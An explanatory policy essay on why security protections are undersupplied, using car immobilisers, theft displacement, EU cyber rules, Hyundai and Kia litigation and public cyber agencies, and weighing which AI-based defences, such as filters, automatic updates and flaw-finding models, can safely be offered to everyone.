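Owners have little reason to pay for protection that mostly saves other people money. Field's *Crime Prevention and the Costs of Auto Theft* estimates that eliminating American car theft would be worth $265 to $305 per car over eight years, counting insurance, police and court costs. An insured owner would gain only about $10, because the insurer pays for most of the loss and rarely lowers the premium for a more secure car. Carmakers sell what buyers will pay for, so the market provides far too little security.

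A subsidy would make protection cheaper, but Field expects only some owners would take it up, and attacks could be diverted to the others. Under the outsider formula, if a subsidy raises coverage to 60% and the displacement rate is 0.18, the other 40% face 27% more risk than if nobody had the protection. Vollaard and van Ours cite evidence that subsidies and publicity campaigns have done little to make people protect their homes. Subsidies suit protections that don't divert attacks, such as offline backups, because partial coverage then harms nobody.

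Legal requirements on manufacturers can protect everyone who buys a product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including software. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell these products with secure default settings and provide free security updates. Where suitable, the updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours.

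But most of these duties apply only to products that go on sale after the deadline, just as Britain required steering locks only on new cars. A camera sold in 2026 may stay connected for ten years without meeting the new standard. The British and Dutch car figures are a reason to monitor what happens to owners of such devices, especially since a scanner can identify an old model more easily than a thief can recognise an old car.

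Liability makes the company that leaves out a protection pay for the harm. In December 2025 Kia and Hyundai settled with a group of US states, which had alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software update. The terms include immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*). The direct payments were small, at up to $4.5 million for owners and $4.5 million for the states' costs (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025).

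Hyundai and Kia may still face a larger bill. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reports that an appeals court revived the litigation in September 2026. *Hyundai та Kia можуть в США втратити 1 мільярд доларів* (Auto24, 2026) says almost 200 insurers may seek more than $1 billion. About 8.3 million cars were eligible for the update, so fitting them with immobilisers at the European cost of roughly $55 each would have cost about $450 million. A company that expected to pay $1 billion for leaving them out would have fitted them. However, the first of these cars went on sale 15 years before the ruling, and executives who expect to leave before any penalty arrives may not be deterred.

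The EU has extended liability to software as well. Under its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a maker can be liable for harm caused by missing security updates. But only individuals can claim compensation, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. A small firm that loses a month's business to ransomware would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

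Public agencies can also provide free protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs Early Warning, which tells organisations about signs of an attack on their networks. Its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, scans systems for known flaws on request. In 2023 the agency also sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. Owners repaired, shielded or disconnected 49% of the devices, which is a good result for a message but left about half of them vulnerable.

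Belgium's cybersecurity centre protects people without requiring them to act. People forward suspicious messages to it, and it passes the addresses of fraudulent websites to internet providers. Anyone who then clicks on a link to one of these sites sees a warning page instead, even if they have never reported a message. This pool of threat signals therefore helps outsiders, which the members-only pools discussed in connection with Bono's model may not do. A criminal also gains nothing by blocking one customer's reports, since any other customer can report the site.

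### AI protections that everyone can have

AI protections differ in how safely a provider can give them to everyone:

| Protection | Can everyone have it? | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters for spam, phishing and scam calls | Yes | Criminals can test messages against them |
| Automatic updates | Yes, on supported devices | Somebody has to write the repair |
| Safeguards against misuse of a model | Yes, including people who don't use it | They can block defenders, and users can remove them from open-weight models |
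| Repairs found by AI | Yes, for shared software | They can reveal the flaw to attackers |
| Model that finds flaws | Yes, but so could attackers | It helps people break in |
| Human analysts | Only by hiring many more | Their time |

Filters are the easiest protection to offer everyone, since covering another million people costs little and doesn't teach criminals how to attack. A provider should still run the filter on its own servers where it can, because a criminal with a copy could privately rewrite a message until it passed. If the criminal has to send test messages through the provider, the provider has a chance to notice each attempt.

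A model that finds flaws in software is harder to share because criminals would have it too. Suppose a criminal with ordinary tools has a 5% chance of breaking into a firm in a given year, and a powerful model raises this to 50% for most firms but cuts it to zero for those that have used the same model to repair their code. If the developer releases the model to everyone and a share *u* of firms use it properly, the average risk becomes (1 − *u*) × 50%. Release makes firms safer on average only if more than 90% of them use the model properly. That is a lot to expect when only about a third of British businesses have a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

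The answer changes once criminals have an equally good model from another source. The risk is then 50% for every firm without the model, and if 30% of firms use it, the average across all firms drops to 35%. Restricting the model no longer keeps that capability from criminals, but it still denies defenders a tool they need. The case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview could therefore expire between late 2026 and mid-2027. A developer could announce in advance that it will widen access for defenders when an open-weight model reaches a stated capability level.

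Sharing repairs avoids much of this problem. A dental practice can't fix its booking program even if it has the best model, because another company owns the code. An automatic update helps the practice without giving a criminal the means to search other programs. The criminal can study the update to learn about the flaw it fixes, but automatic installation leaves less time to exploit that flaw.

If only one organisation uses a piece of code, an AI developer or public agency could scan it on request and return only the repairs, without letting the owner give the model instructions. Anthropic's OSS Scanner does something close to this for open-source projects, and a public version could serve the small companies that write software for schools or clinics. It would need enough staff to check who owns the code before each scan, since a criminal who submitted stolen code would receive a list of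 its weaknesses.

### Objections to protecting everyone

Manufacturers pass the cost of a mandate on to buyers, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. A €50 immobiliser adds 0.5% to the price of a €10,000 car but 0.1% to the price of a €50,000 one. But owners of cheap cars also saw the largest percentage drop in theft. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the device reduced theft by about half for the two smallest classes of car and by about 15% for executive cars, though the 15% could be due to chance. Executive cars were roughly four times as likely to be stolen to begin with, so the number of thefts averted per car may have been similar.

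Poorer people probably suffer more from the wait than from the price, because they are more likely to own old cars and live in old homes. They may also need the protection more. Field cites American figures from the 1980s in which renters' vehicles were more than twice as likely to be stolen as homeowners'. A rule for new products could therefore come with free upgrades for old ones, starting where the risk is highest.

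For software, the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. If meeting a security standard costs a company €200,000, that is €2 each for 100,000 customers but €1,000 each for 200. A strict rule could therefore drive useful products for small professions off the market. Free testing by a public agency would be a better response than an exemption, which would leave those customers without protection.

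People might also take less care once they feel safe. Vollaard and van Ours looked for this in new Dutch homes and found no sign of it. About 17% of households had a burglar alarm both before and after the rule, and controlling for alarms, shutters, outside lights and extra locks hardly changed the rule's estimated effect. The survey couldn't show whether people left windows open more often. But most residents probably didn't know their windows met a new standard, so the windows are unlikely to have made them careless.

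A mandate could weaken the incentive to invent something better, because once the law names a device, a manufacturer may gain nothing by improving on it. In 1971, British police complained that officers could defeat many of the new steering locks. Unlike German locks, these did not have to pass tests at a central facility. Field argues that a well-designed standard would encourage invention. If owners will pay only about $10 for security, nobody has much reason to develop a $100 device that saves society $250. But if the government promises to raise the standard on set dates when a better device has been shown to work, it creates a market for that device.

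A related objection is that early buyers pay to develop products that later become cheap. Immobilisers first appeared in expensive cars, around 1990, and the EU required them only when about a fifth of new Dutch cars already had one. This is a good reason not to require a device before anyone has tried it, but a weaker reason to leave wider adoption to the market, given how far the United States fell behind. AI prices may fall faster than car prices did, but cheaper AI also helps attackers, so outsiders could still be exposed while they wait for protection to become cheaper.

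If everyone relies on one design, a single flaw can expose them all. In 2012 researchers found a weakness in a chip that many carmakers used in their immobilisers, and Volkswagen went to court to delay publication. The details came out in 2015, but carmakers could not easily replace the chips in cars already on the road. Automatic updates carry a similar risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

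Requiring a result rather than a particular product reduces the risk of a shared failure somewhat, because it lets companies use different filters. Suppose two filters each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If everyone uses the same filter, there is a 1% chance that everybody loses protection at once. If half use each filter and they fail independently, that chance drops to 0.01%, although the expected number of people affected stays the same. Companies can also release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed and waited for problems, it would have crashed about 85,000. But waiting leaves the other 99% without the repair for longer, so when attackers are already using the flaw, a company may have to release the update faster and accept more risk that it is faulty.

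Attackers will also concentrate on a defence that everybody uses, because a way around it works everywhere. Car thieves took about ten years to find a practical way to reprogram engines and start cars without the original key. Insurance Business' *Auto theft falls 23%, but tech crimes rise* describes newer methods, such as relaying the signal from a key inside the owner's house. Thefts still fell overall, probably because these methods require more equipment and skill than hot-wiring.

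Account security shows the same pattern. In a 2019 study by Google and two American universities, a code sent by text message stopped every automated attack and 96% of mass phishing attacks, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. To get past the code, attackers usually had to spend time on one victim, so it protects most people from criminals who depend on volume. AI may weaken this protection by reducing the time a personalised attack takes, and it would be rash to expect a new digital defence to last ten years.

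A software company can replace a weak defence for everyone in days, while a carmaker has to wait for old cars to go off the road. That advantage lasts only as long as the company supports the product. The Cyber Resilience Act normally requires at least five years of support, and longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product for longer. Someone who still uses a router after support ends is in much the same position as the owner of an old car without an immobiliser.
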